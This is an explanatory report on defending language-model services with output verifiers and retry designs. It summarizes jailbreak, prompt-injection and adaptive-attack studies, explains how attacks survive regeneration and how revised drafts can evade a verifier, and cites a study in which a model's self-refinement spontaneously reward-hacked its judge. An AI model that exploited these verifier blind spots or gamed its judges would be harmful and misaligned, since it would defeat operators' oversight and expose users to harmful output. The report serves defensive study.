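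Some of the paper's numbers don't fit together well. In the comparison of components, it reports a recall of 91.8% for the full system, which implies that 8.2% of harmful items got through, twice the headline figure. It also reports that adaptive attacks succeed 24.1% of the time against a rule that rejects an item only when both checks flag it. Such a rule should let through at least as many attacks as the intent check alone, which let through 28.6%. Separate runs or different counting methods might explain the differences, but the exact percentages deserve less confidence than the ranking.

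The adaptive test was also milder than an attack by a persistent person, who can revise a prompt after each refusal. The rewriting model did not learn from the system's verdicts. Because all three reviewers are copies of one model, a disguise that the model consistently fails to recognise could get past every stage.

### Attacks that at least one filter caught

*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more optimistic result. At least one filter could detect nearly all of the jailbreak methods tested. The researchers ran ten published methods against seven language models, then applied six filters to the prompts and, where the filter allowed it, to the answers. The filters included Llama Guard, several other trained detectors, and o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI prompted to act as a reviewer.

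This shows that earlier studies, which attacked models without filters, probably overestimated how often the same attacks would work on a complete service. But it doesn't show that any single filter is enough. If one filter catches only the first half of a set of attacks and another only the second half, at least one filter catches every attack, but an operator who installs only one of them misses half. The measured results varied widely. Against GPT-4o, one attack method got past Llama Guard at both the prompt and the answer in 48% of cases, while o3 let through 4%.

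PromptGuard, one of the most successful filters, also flagged every harmless prompt in the test. In practice, an attack that only PromptGuard catches can't be stopped without blocking legitimate users too. The reviewer built on o3 caught 99% of undisguised harmful requests but wrongly flagged 14% of harmless ones. Llama Guard caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6%.

Running all the filters together would combine their false alarms. Even without PromptGuard, the other five would wrongly reject at least 14% of the harmless prompts, and about 36% if their mistakes were independent. Xin and colleagues matched these prompts to the topics of the harmful ones, so the filters would wrongly reject a smaller share of everyday prompts, but the combined rate would still exceed that of the worst single filter.

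The study also leaves adaptive attacks largely untested. Most of the methods were designed to defeat the model's own training, not the filters, which were added later. Methods that produced more natural-looking prompts did better against some of the filters. An attacker who knew which filter the service used could search for its weaknesses, and it would not help the operator that a different filter would have caught the attack.

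### Choosing between a classifier and a reviewer

Mariaccia and colleagues found that general models with a simple prompt detected harmful requests better than five specialised products. A larger comparison a year later, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), qualifies this result. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers. On undisguised harmful content, the best systems of both kinds caught between 93% and 96%, with similarly low false alarm rates. General models had the higher median detection rate on three of four jailbreak datasets, while two specialised detectors led on prompt injection.

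The result on undisguised content is the closest guide to how an output verifier would perform, because the jailbreak datasets consist of prompts. It may still be too favourable, since the harmful answers were written in plain language by a model without safeguards, whereas an attacker may get the model to disguise its answer. The advantage of general models on disguised prompts might extend to disguised answers, but an operator would have to test that.

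Classifiers are usually faster than language models used as reviewers. Waibl and colleagues found that specialised systems were about five times faster at the median on content moderation. The gap was far larger in tests by Xin and colleagues, where Llama Guard took 0.028 seconds to check an exchange and o3 took 7.22 seconds. The system by Thota and colleagues took 2.81 seconds per check, roughly twice as long as their single reviewer.

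Cost depends on both the type of model and how the operator runs it. A small open model on the operator's own hardware can be cheap in either role. The o3 reviewer cost just under one cent per exchange, or about $960 for 100,000 drafts. In jailbreak tests by Waibl and colleagues, the leading closed models cost 10 to 100 times as much as specialised systems.

An operator can edit a reviewer's instructions in minutes, while a classifier may need new examples and more training. But the edit may have less effect than the operator expects. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges, some of them general models and others built for safety work. The judges were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when a new definition of safety conflicted with the one they had learned in training. A medical service could therefore tell its reviewer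 to allow detailed discussion of drug doses and still have those answers rejected. The service should test each new rule on examples where the old and new rules lead to different verdicts, and train a classifier if the reviewer keeps following the old one.

A verifier's independence from the generator depends on where the verifier comes from, and a classifier is not automatically more independent than a reviewer. Anthropic, for example, builds classifiers from Claude models to guard other Claude models. A business that rents its generator can easily choose a reviewer from another company, if it is allowed to share its users' conversations with that company.

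Many operators can combine the two in a cascade, with a classifier checking every draft and a reviewer from a different developer checking the uncertain cases. Thota and colleagues recommend their own system for this second stage because of its cost. The reviewer can't correct the classifier's misses if it never receives them, so the operator should also send it a random sample of passed drafts to find what the classifier misses.

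## Why a new answer can carry the original attack

When a service rejects a draft and generates another, it often sends the same prompt to the same model and checks the result with the same verifier. An attack that caused the first harmful draft can therefore cause a second.

No published study appears to have tested this directly, by varying only what a service carries over from a rejected draft and measuring how often the next draft is harmful. The mechanism is therefore an inference from how these systems work. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It describes a system that regenerates an answer one step at a time. A small language model writes each step and a larger one checks it, using a trained network that scores the larger model's activations for safety. If the score is too low, the system deletes the step, inserts a reminder to check for harm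 and refuse if necessary, generates 20 replacements, and keeps the one with the best safety score.

The team ran seven published kinds of jailbreak against the system, with and without the reminder. On Qwen3-32B, an open model, 65% of attacks succeeded with no defence. When the system generated 20 replacements, 44% succeeded without the reminder and 7% with it. On a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters, the corresponding figures were 51%, 45% and 7%. A single replacement with the reminder stopped more attacks than 20 without it, with 27% succeeding on Qwen3-32B and 16% on the DeepSeek model.

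When the system used the same safety scores to refuse outright, only 1% of attacks on Qwen3-32B succeeded, so poor detection doesn't explain the 44%. The system must have flagged most of the attacks that still succeeded after resampling.

Xu and colleagues argue that a jailbreak makes safe continuations rare without eliminating them. If one continuation in a hundred is safe, 20 draws have an 18% chance of including a safe one. If the reminder makes one in ten safe, the chance rises to 88%. But the reminder adds an instruction and leaves the attacker's prompt in place, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the old context caused the harm.

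### What carries over to the second attempt

The most obvious way for an attack to carry over is through the prompt. Resampling changes the wording of the answer, but the prompt still contains whatever led the model to write harmful content. This appears in the logs as repeated rejections of the same request for the same reason. The system by Xu and colleagues intervened 3.8 times per jailbreak prompt, 0.3 times per harmless prompt that resembled a harmful one, and 0.04 times per ordinary maths or science question. A verifier that wrongly rejects a whole topic would also produce repeated rejections, so the pattern is a reason to stop resampling but doesn't prove an attack. To remove the attack from the prompt, the service has to replace the prompt with a plain restatement of the request.

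Replacing the latest message does little if the attack is somewhere else. A user can spread a request over several turns, and a third party can plant instructions in a file or a search result. If the service includes the same material in the second attempt, it includes the attack too. When unrelated users get rejections involving the same document, this suggests that the document contains planted text. When rejections continue after a user rewords the latest message but stop in a new conversation, this suggests that an earlier turn is responsible. An operator can check by replaying the request with one item removed at a time. The service can then leave out whatever caused the problem, or supply only the facts that the answer needs. This can hurt honest users, since a question about a contract is hard to answer without the contract.

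A service that revises a draft usually keeps it in context, because the model needs something to revise. The model can then copy the harmful content, along with any language that the attack led it to write, such as a claim that the content is for staff training. Xu and colleagues delete the flagged step because they expect that keeping it would make a safe continuation less likely, though they didn't test the deletion separately. An operator can detect this copying by looking for long passages that the two drafts share, especially near the text that caused the rejection. Discarding the draft prevents the copying, but the model then has to write the whole answer again.

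The verifier's comments can also help harmful content reach the new answer. A comment that quotes the forbidden content returns it to the model's context, even if the service has discarded the draft. A comment about one passage also encourages the model to leave the others unchanged. A sign of this is a second draft that passes after the model changes only the sentences that the comments mention. The service can withhold the comments or pass on only the category of the violation, but honest users then get less precise corrections.

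Finally, the verifier is likely to miss the same things on the second check as on the first. Suppose a draft contains two harmful passages and the verifier recognises only one. If the model removes that passage and keeps the other, the new answer passes. The verifier's log records this as an ordinary pass, so to find such cases the operator has to send a sample of the answers released after a rejection to a different verifier or a human reviewer, and look for disagreements. Using a different verifier for the second check reduces the problem if it doesn't miss the same things.

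### Why a revised draft can pass and still be harmful

Detailed comments let the model satisfy the verifier either by removing the harm or by removing only the features the verifier used to recognise it. The model can do the latter without intending to deceive, since it may edit the sentence criticised in the comment and leave the same information elsewhere in the answer.

The verifier's usual miss rate is a poor guide to how often it will miss harmful content in revised drafts, because the model has edited those drafts to meet the verifier's objections. Suppose the verifier rejects 100 harmful drafts, and revision makes 80 of them harmless. At its usual miss rate of, say, 5%, the verifier would pass one of the 20 that are still harmful. If the edits raise the miss rate to 50%, it would pass ten.

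*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in essay editing. GPT-3.5 revised 23 college application essays over five rounds, while a second copy of the model commented on and scored them. Human readers scored the essays by the same criteria. The model's scores rose well above the human scores, which stalled and then fell in the last round. The exception was grammar and punctuation, where both sets of scores kept rising.

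Another copy of the model that read each essay without the earlier rounds gave scores close to the human ones, so using a model as a judge does not by itself explain the inflated scores. The gap was largest when the writer and the judge both had access to the previous three rounds, and it was no longer statistically significant when they had access to different numbers of rounds. The effect was milder in GPT-4.

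Essay quality is subjective, and nobody was attacking the judge, so the effect may not be the same size in safety checks. But the experiment supports judging each new draft without the earlier drafts and comments. An exchange classifier can still receive the user's conversation, but it doesn't need its own earlier feedback.

### One request in three designs

Suppose a user asks about topic T. The answer has a harmless part, A, and a forbidden part, B. The prompt also contains a framing, F, which leads the model to include B. The first draft covers both parts, and the verifier rejects it with the comment that it contains B.

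In the first design, the service resamples from the same prompt. The model receives F again and will probably include B again, in different words. The verifier may catch the new version, or it may miss it because of the new wording. Resampling can help an honest user whose harmless answer was rejected over an unlucky phrase, but during an attack it mostly gives the verifier another chance to miss B.

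In the second design, the service gives the model its rejected draft and the comment, usually with the original prompt, and asks for a revision. The revision should keep A and delete all of B, but the model may delete only the sentence that the comment identified and leave the rest of B under another heading. The original prompt may also contain an instruction to include B, which contradicts the comment.

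In the third design, the service restates the request without F and sends the model only the restatement, "explain A and B". When the request is in plain words, a model with reasonable safety training is more likely to decline B and explain only A. The restatement should therefore keep B visible, because a vague question about T may hide the detail that would have led the model to refuse.

If a model writes the restatement from the original prompt, F can influence that model too. If it works from the rejected draft instead, it doesn't see the prompt, but it still sees any attack text the draft contains. Restatement can also give honest users a worse answer, since a short version of the network administrator's question might omit the system her machines run.

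| | Resample | Revise | Restate and start afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Kept | Usually kept | Replaced |
| Earlier turns and files | Kept | Usually kept | Kept only if reattached |
| Rejected draft | Dropped | Kept | Dropped |
| Verifier's comments | Not used | Kept | Dropped |
| Verifier's blind spot | Same | Same | Same |

The last row changes only if the service also changes the verifier. In every design, the final check should cover the new answer together with the original conversation, because a harmless restatement can make a harmful answer look less harmful than it is.

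### Revision with the attack still in context

*Break the Breakout* (Kim and Cho, 2025) tested repeated revision on three small open models. When a scoring model judged an answer harmful, the language model wrote feedback on its own answer and then a new version, with the user's prompt, the previous answer and the feedback in context. The loop ended when an answer passed or after a set limit of up to ten rounds. The model's instructions for revising were to begin with a refusal, explain the risks and offer a safe alternative, so a successful revision was closer to a helpful refusal than to a repaired answer.

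The test used 619 jailbreak prompts, many of them several times, for 2,623 attempts on each of three models. Without a defence, most attacks succeeded on Zephyr and Starling, which had little safety training, and 12% succeeded on Llama 2, which had been safety-trained. One round of revision reduced Llama 2's rate to zero.

Kim and Cho found that most of the failures arose in the rewriting. Typically, the feedback correctly identified the harm, but the model still followed the instructions in the original jailbreak. This is the most direct observation of an attack surviving into a second draft. To prevent this, Kim and Cho put the prompt and the answer into a structured data format so that the model would treat them as material to work on instead of as instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded after each number of rounds.

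| Rounds of revision | Zephyr, plain text | Zephyr, data format | Starling, plain text | Starling, data format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 79.7% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Most of the gain came early. For Zephyr with plain text, the first round eliminated 93% of the harmful answers, the second 45% of those that remained, and the fourth only about 10%. The slowdown could have occurred because some prompts kept producing harmful answers however often the model tried again, or because the scoring model kept flagging some harmless answers as harmful however they were revised.

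The low final figures should also be treated with caution because the same scoring model appears both to have ended the loop and to have counted the successful attacks. A harmful answer that the model missed would therefore leave the loop and count as safe. The model classified 95.6% of answers correctly on a standard test collection, so its 4.4% error rate was higher than most of the final figures.

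Revision had a mixed effect on helpfulness. A second scoring model rated Starling's safe answers at 4.5 on average without a defence, 4.2 after one round of revision, and 3.9 with the data format. Zephyr's average rose from 5.0 to 5.4 after revision, or to 5.1 with the data format. The first figure for each model comes from answers that were safe from the start, and the others come from answers that revision had made safe, so the comparisons cover different prompts. All the prompts were attacks, so the results don't show how much helpfulness honest users would lose.

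Revision helped one model much less in an earlier test. In *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Gallego (2024) had models criticise and rewrite their answers once, also with the prompt, draft and criticism in context. Attack success fell only from 91% to 79% on Mistral-7B, but from 70% to 10% on the larger Mixtral. When a model trained to judge answers wrote the criticism instead, attack success fell to 54% on Mistral-7B and 4% on Mixtral. Averaging the weights of the judge and the original model, so that one model did both jobs, reduced it to 21% on Mistral-7B and zero on Mixtral.

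All of these versions kept the prompt and the draft in context. A capable model given good criticism can therefore overcome an attack that is still in its context, but an operator can't assume that a weaker model will. Neither Gallego nor Kim and Cho reported testing against attackers who adapted to the revision process.

### Criticism from a second model

*Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses two models. A reviewer model checks the user's prompt and attaches a warning if it finds a problem. An answering model then responds, and the reviewer checks the answer. If the reviewer finds a problem with the answer, the answering model writes one correction from the draft and the criticism, without the original prompt. The system releases that correction without another check.

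The team tried 96 fixed attack prompts and judged the answers by hand. To measure false alarms, they also wrote 96 harmless prompts in the same manipulative styles. In the table, the same kind of model fills both roles.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Bergeron | Attacks detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.5% | 4.5% | 95% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.5% | 6% | 83% | 21% |
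| Llama 2 | 50.5% | 7% | 97% | 85% |
| Mistral | 72.5% | 29.5% | 79% | 7% |

Mistral failed to detect 21% of the attacks, yet 29.5% succeeded, so at least 8.5%, or about eight of the 96, succeeded after the second model had flagged them. Pisano and colleagues suggest that the first model failed to correct what the second had found, and that one pass may not be enough. Their results don't separate the warning on the prompt from the correction of the answer, so it is unclear which step failed. Checking the corrected answer before release might have caught some of these cases, but only those where the second model could detect the remaining problem.

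Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if that model is also good at the task. When Mistral reviewed GPT-3.5, 16% of attacks succeeded, compared with 6% when GPT-3.5 reviewed itself. With Llama 2 as the reviewer, only 3% succeeded, but it raised false alarms on most harmless prompts, including 95% of a set of ordinary exam questions.

Pisano and colleagues didn't report an adaptive test. Their results show that a system can detect an attack and still let it through, but companies have long since replaced the models they tested, so we can't infer much about current services from the percentages.

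### Starting again from an inferred request

*Backtranslation* is the closest of these defences to a fresh restatement. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model first answers the user's prompt. A second model reads only that answer and infers what request might have produced it. The first model then receives the inferred request. If it refuses, the service refuses the user; otherwise, the service discards the new answer and releases the original.

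The second attempt therefore serves only to test the first answer. The inferred request leaves out the attacker's wording, so a model that went along with a disguised request may refuse the same request in plain words. An honest user whose prompt passes the test gets the model's first answer unchanged.

This is the only defence in this section that was tested against an attack that adjusted to it. Wang and colleagues used an automated attack that rewrites its prompt after each reply. They first ran it against the unprotected model and tried the resulting prompts on the protected one. They then ran it directly against the protected system. The table shows the share of 50 harmful requests that each system blocked.

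| Model | No defence | Backtranslation, attack unaware of it | Backtranslation, attack run against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 88% | 76% |
| Llama 2 | 64% | 98% | 94% |
| Vicuna | 8% | 94% | 56% |

For Vicuna, attack success rose from 6% to 44% once the attack could adapt to the defence. Backtranslation depends on the model refusing harmful requests when they are stated plainly, and Vicuna had received little safety training, which may explain the increase. The defence's stronger results on Llama 2 fit this explanation. Backtranslation still did better on Vicuna than the other defences, none of which blocked more than 6% of attacks under the same conditions.

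The figures probably overstate how well the defence works. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 10, and anything below 10 counted as blocked, so a partly harmful answer could count as a success. The adaptive attack also used only the system's replies, and Wang and colleagues didn't run adaptive versions of the attacks that use a model's internal calculations. They acknowledge that coded answers may defeat the model that infers the request.

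The defence had only a small effect on ordinary answers from the two stronger models. GPT-4 rated the quality of answers to 80 harmless prompts, and the average rating fell from 8.71 to 8.60 for GPT-3.5, from 7.36 to 7.26 for Llama 2, and from 6.80 to 6.34 for Vicuna. With Vicuna, the average time per prompt rose from 42 to 87 seconds. Stopping the second answer after 20 tokens, which is usually enough to identify a refusal, reduced this to 50 seconds and, in a separate test, lowered the share of attacks blocked only from 98% to 96%.

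A poorly inferred request can cause a false alarm, so the system also checks whether the request plausibly fits the original answer. If it doesn't, the system releases the answer without completing the test. For Vicuna, this rule improved the quality rating from 6.11 to 6.34 without reducing the share of non-adaptive attacks blocked. But the rule is risky when a service uses backtranslation to reconsider a draft that its verifier has already rejected. In that case, the service should refuse if the inferred request doesn't fit.

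Backtranslation never releases the newly written answer, so it doesn't show how safe that answer would be. An operator who wants to release it would need to test its safety separately, including with attacks aimed at the restatement.

### When another answer is better than a refusal

Each of these designs accepts some risk to give honest users an answer. When Xu and colleagues tested their regeneration method on Qwen3-32B, 7% of attacks succeeded, and the system refused 10% of the harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When the system instead refused at the first flag, using the same safety scores, 1% of attacks succeeded, but it refused 73% of those harmless prompts.

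Regeneration helped here in large part because the verifier was unreliable. When the team used a separate small classifier and refused whatever it flagged, 2% of attacks succeeded and the system refused 22% of the harmless prompts. With this classifier, regeneration prevented fewer unnecessary refusals than before, and it still let through more attacks than refusing did. The attacks were all fixed in advance, so an attacker who knew that the service would regenerate might widen the difference.

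An operator should therefore measure the verifier's false alarm rate before adding regeneration. Anthropic's January 2026 weapons classifiers flagged so little real traffic that a second answer would have helped few honest users. A service with a less accurate verifier would gain more from regeneration, but improving the verifier may help the same users without giving an attacker a second answer.

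## How retries change the chance that a harmful answer is released

Each retry adds a draft that could be harmful and get past the verifier. The added risk depends largely on how often the attack produces harmful drafts and on whether the verifier repeats its mistakes. The worked figures below illustrate this with invented inputs.

### The retry formula

Suppose an attacker sends one request to a service that resamples after each rejection. Let h be the chance that a draft is harmful, m the verifier's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. The verifier rejects a draft if it catches a harmful one or wrongly flags a harmless one, so the chance of a rejection is

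r = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f.

The service releases a harmful answer on the first draft with probability hm. To release one on the second draft, it must first reject a draft, so the probability is r × hm. For the third draft it is r² × hm, and so on. If the service allows at most k drafts and refuses when all of them fail, the release rate of harm is

hm(1 + r + … + r^(k−1)) = hm(1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

A strong attack might make 90% of drafts harmful (h = 0.9), while a good verifier might miss 2% of harmful drafts (m = 0.02) and reject 1% of harmless ones (f = 0.01). Each draft then has an 88.3% chance of being rejected (r = 0.883) and a 1.8% chance of being harmful and passing the verifier (hm = 0.018). The service releases a harmful answer 1.8% of the time if it allows one draft, 4.8% if it allows up to three, and 15.4% if it retries without limit.

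The last figure, 15.4%, is the share of passing drafts that are harmful for this attack, since 1 − r is the chance that a draft passes. A service that retries without limit will eventually release a passing draft, so this share is also the chance that it releases a harmful one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same formula for the chance that a system submits a correct answer when its verifier accepts some wrong ones.

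If every draft is harmful (h = 1), the release rate is 1 − 0.98^k, which approaches 1 as k grows. On average, the verifier would reject 49 drafts before passing one.

### What removing the attack buys

With two drafts and h still at 0.9, the release rate is 3.4%. If the service takes the attack out of the context before regenerating, and h falls to 0.1 on the second draft, the rate is

0.018 + 0.883 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 2.0%.

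The second draft now adds about 0.2 percentage points instead of 1.6.

This assumes that the verifier still misses only 2% of the harmful drafts that remain, which may not hold if the model revises the rejected draft to fix what the verifier flagged. If the miss rate on the second draft rose to 50%, the total would be 6.2%, which is worse than resampling with the attack unchanged. Revision and resampling break even at a miss rate of 18%. An operator who reports only that revision makes most drafts harmless has therefore left out the verifier's miss rate on the rest, which is also needed to compare the two methods.

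### When the verifier repeats its mistakes

The formula treats each draft as an independent draw, but every draft answers the same prompt and faces the same verifier. In the most dependent case, the verifier always misses harmful drafts from 2% of attack prompts and always catches those from the rest. Attacks in the 2% usually succeed on the first draft and the others never succeed, so the rate of harmful releases stays near 1.8% however many drafts the service allows.

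The table compares these extremes with a mixed case, in which the verifier misses every harmful draft for 1% of attack prompts and about 1% of harmful drafts for the rest. The average miss rate is 2% in every column.

| Most drafts allowed | Independent misses | Mixed | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 11.0% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
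| No limit | 15.4% | 9.2% | 1.8% |

Real verifiers probably fall between the extremes. Some misses depend on wording, which changes from draft to draft. Eiras and colleagues found that restyling an answer was enough to change some safety judges' verdicts. Other misses come from a disguise that the verifier can't interpret, and a new draft in the same disguise will get past it too.

Iyengar found both patterns in verifiers that check correctness instead of safety. In one experiment, the verifier was the small set of public tests that comes with a programming problem, and the full set of tests showed which programs were correct. For most problems the public tests passed no wrong programs, but for some they passed many, which is close to the persistent case. In another experiment, eight language models judged answers to maths problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least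 six of them. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine slightly increased the acceptance of wrong answers, but on a set of hard science questions it cut acceptance by a quarter. Repeating the judgement therefore helps with only some material, and an operator can't tell which without testing.

The chance of a harmful draft can also vary between prompts, which can make retries more dangerous than the formula suggests. Suppose 90% of attack prompts always produce harmful drafts and 10% never do. The average h is still 0.9, and one draft still gives a release rate of 1.8%. Three drafts give 5.3%, close to the 4.8% in the independent case. But with no limit on retries, the rate is 90%, because the verifier eventually misses a harmful draft for every prompt that always produces them.

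### Measuring where a pipeline lies

An operator can run the same attack prompts through the pipeline with one draft allowed and then with three. If the release rate barely changes, the verifier's misses are mostly persistent. If it rises from 1.8% to nearly 5%, they are close to independent.

In a fuller test, the operator generates many drafts for each prompt and sends all of them to the verifier, even after one has passed. Human reviewers or a separate verifier label the harmful drafts. The operator then calculates h and m for each prompt, applies the formula to each pair of values, and averages the results. Averaging h and m before applying the formula would hide important differences between prompts.

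An average over many requests can misrepresent how retries affect each one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied recorded jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Repeated attempts on any single request succeeded about as often as they would if the attempts were independent. The average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, because attempts on some requests almost never succeeded. The exception was a small Llama 3 model, which was eventually jailbroken on every request, so its average rose quickly.

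Estimating each request separately creates a different problem, because a request that never succeeds in 100 attempts gets an estimated success rate of zero, although its true rate might be one in 500. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates across requests, which allows for rates that are low but not zero. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Using each request's observed rate gave an error of 12.04 points, mostly because it predicted too few successes.

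They tested models without a separate output verifier, but an operator can apply the same method to a whole pipeline by counting each harmful release as a success. The fitted curve holds only for the attacks and requests used to fit it. The labels also need care, since Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that picking the most harmful of many answers can amplify the judge's false positives.

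### The attacker's own repeats

The retry limit applies to one request, but an attacker can send the request again. If each submission independently has probability p of releasing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one release in n submissions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Over 50 submissions, a release rate of 1.8% per submission gives about a 60% chance of at least one release, and a rate of 4.8% gives about a 91% chance.

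Each automatic retry gives the attacker another attempt without another request. The service in the example allows up to three drafts per request and checks an average of 2.66 drafts per attack request, so 50 attack requests produce about 133 drafts. Retries therefore weaken any limit on requests per account unless the limit counts drafts.

Repeated submissions may not be independent either. The table compares measured success rates for prompt injection against four Claude models with the rates we would expect from the single-attempt result if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported the result for Opus 4.6, which was operating software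 through a graphical interface without additional safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Nearly 100% |

Each measured rate is below the prediction but far above the rate for one attempt. The gap between prediction and measurement is modest over 10 or 15 attempts and much larger over 100, as expected if some attacks hardly ever work. These tests measured attacks on whole models, not on an output verifier, and the benchmarks differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The results suggest that assuming independence gives a reasonable rough estimate for a few attempts but a poor one for hundreds. The assumption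 could also underestimate the chance of success for an attacker who learns from each refusal, and Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks.

### Who benefits from another draft

Retries are meant to help honest users, so the risk they add has to be weighed against how many of those users they help. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which 200 are attacks like the one above. The other 99,800 never produce a harmful draft, but the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of their drafts. If all errors are independent, each round of drafts has the following results.

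| Draft | Honest users answered | Harmful answers released |
|---|---|---|
| First | 98,802 | 3.6 |
| Second | 988 | 3.2 |
| Third | 10 | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 2.5 |

Allowing a second draft helps about 310 honest users for each extra harmful release. Allowing a third helps only three or four, because 156 of the 166 requests that reach it are attacks. An operator who considers one harmful release as bad as 100 unnecessary refusals should therefore allow a second draft but not a third. For weapons instructions, where a single release could matter more than thousands of refusals, even a second draft is hard to justify.

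False alarms can also persist across drafts. If the verifier rejects every answer on a harmless topic, more drafts help nobody. A third draft helps most when each new draft clears some, but not all, of the remaining false alarms. If each cleared half, the third would help about 250 people, or nearly 90 for each extra harmful release. An operator can estimate how many people each draft helps by sampling the requests that passed on that draft and counting how many came from honest users.

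### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same trade-off in programming. They had language models write up to 200 programs for each task and submit the first to pass a basic set of tests. They then used a larger set of tests to check whether that program was correct. A model earned one point for a correct program, lost a chosen number of points for a faulty one, and scored zero if none of its programs passed the basic tests.

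Even when computation carried no penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten. With a four-point penalty for a faulty program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in that experiment. In the paper's mathematical model, a ten-point penalty reduced the best number to zero for almost every language model, so it was better not to attempt the task.

Later attempts did worse because most of the easy tasks had already passed. In the paper's model, a task is either easy or hard, and each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. The formula for r above also gives the chance of a rejection, with faulty programs in place of harmful drafts. With the values that Stroebl and colleagues give for one Llama model, 42% of tasks are hard at the start. The chance that a task is hard rises to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. The third attempt then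 has a 21% chance of producing a faulty program that passes and a 15% chance of producing a correct one that passes.

Attacks, like hard tasks, are overrepresented among requests that need several retries, so answers that pass on later drafts are more likely to be harmful. In the example with 100,000 requests, about 0.3% of the answers that pass on the second draft are harmful, compared with 10% of those that pass on the third. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning. Human experts checked answers that had passed a verifier, and the more attempts a model had needed, the more likely its answer was to be wrong. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) argues mathematically that when good answers are rare, drawing more samples makes false acceptances more likely.

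The programming results don't establish how many attempts a safety pipeline should allow. Nobody was trying to fool the tests, and the researchers assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program, whereas the main reason to retry after a safety check is that it may have rejected a harmless answer. For some models, the false positive rate also rose only slowly with more attempts, which Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain, and this made the best number of attempts much higher.

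Iyengar's later analysis gives another reason to revisit the cap when the generator changes. On one set of programming tasks, 1.5% of a weak model's wrong programs passed the basic tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. If safety verifiers behave similarly, a more capable generator could raise the miss rate even with the same verifier. Verifiers that give a score may need only a new threshold. When Iyengar reset the thresholds of 19 scoring models for each generator, the stronger generator's wrong answers no longer passed more often than the weaker one's.

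### A low cap that ends in refusal

A low cap on retries also protects an operator who doesn't yet know how the verifier's mistakes are distributed. In the examples that resample from the same prompt and have a 1.8% release rate with one draft, the rate is between 1.8% and 3.6% with two drafts, and between 1.8% and 90% with no limit. For most services, one retry is therefore a sensible maximum until testing supports more, and the attack should preferably be removed from the context before that retry. Where a single harmful answer could be catastrophic, the service should refuse after the first rejection.

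The cap works only if the service refuses when the last draft fails. Some designs release the final attempt without checking it. Pisano and colleagues' design did this with its corrected answer. If the service in the example checked two drafts and then released a third unchecked, with the attack still in the prompt, its release rate would be about 74% instead of 4.8%.

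## Handing a flagged request to a less capable model

In the examples above, every retry goes back to the model that wrote the rejected draft. Anthropic instead passes many flagged requests to an older or less capable model, which answers under its own safeguards. As of November 2026, it does this for most of its current Claude models, including the Fable family (the most capable available to the general public), the Opus family just below it, and the lighter Sonnet 5.5. Haiku 5.5, another light model, has no built-in fallback, so developers have to set up any retry themselves. Mythos uses the same underlying model as Fable but has looser safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it directly.

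### From the flag to the labelled answer

Suppose the network administrator asks a Fable model how the worm spreads and attaches a log file. The classifiers check her question and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A fragment of malicious code in the log could trigger a flag even if her question alone would not.

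If the flag concerns cybersecurity, the service runs the same request on Opus 4.8. The answer is labeled with that model's name, and Anthropic's own apps also show a notice explaining the switch. The service handles flags in other categories differently. The table draws on Anthropic's developer documentation and its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Category | What triggers it | What follows |
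|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Malware, exploit development, penetration testing | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology | Dangerous lab methods, research with both medical and military uses | Opus 5 answers |
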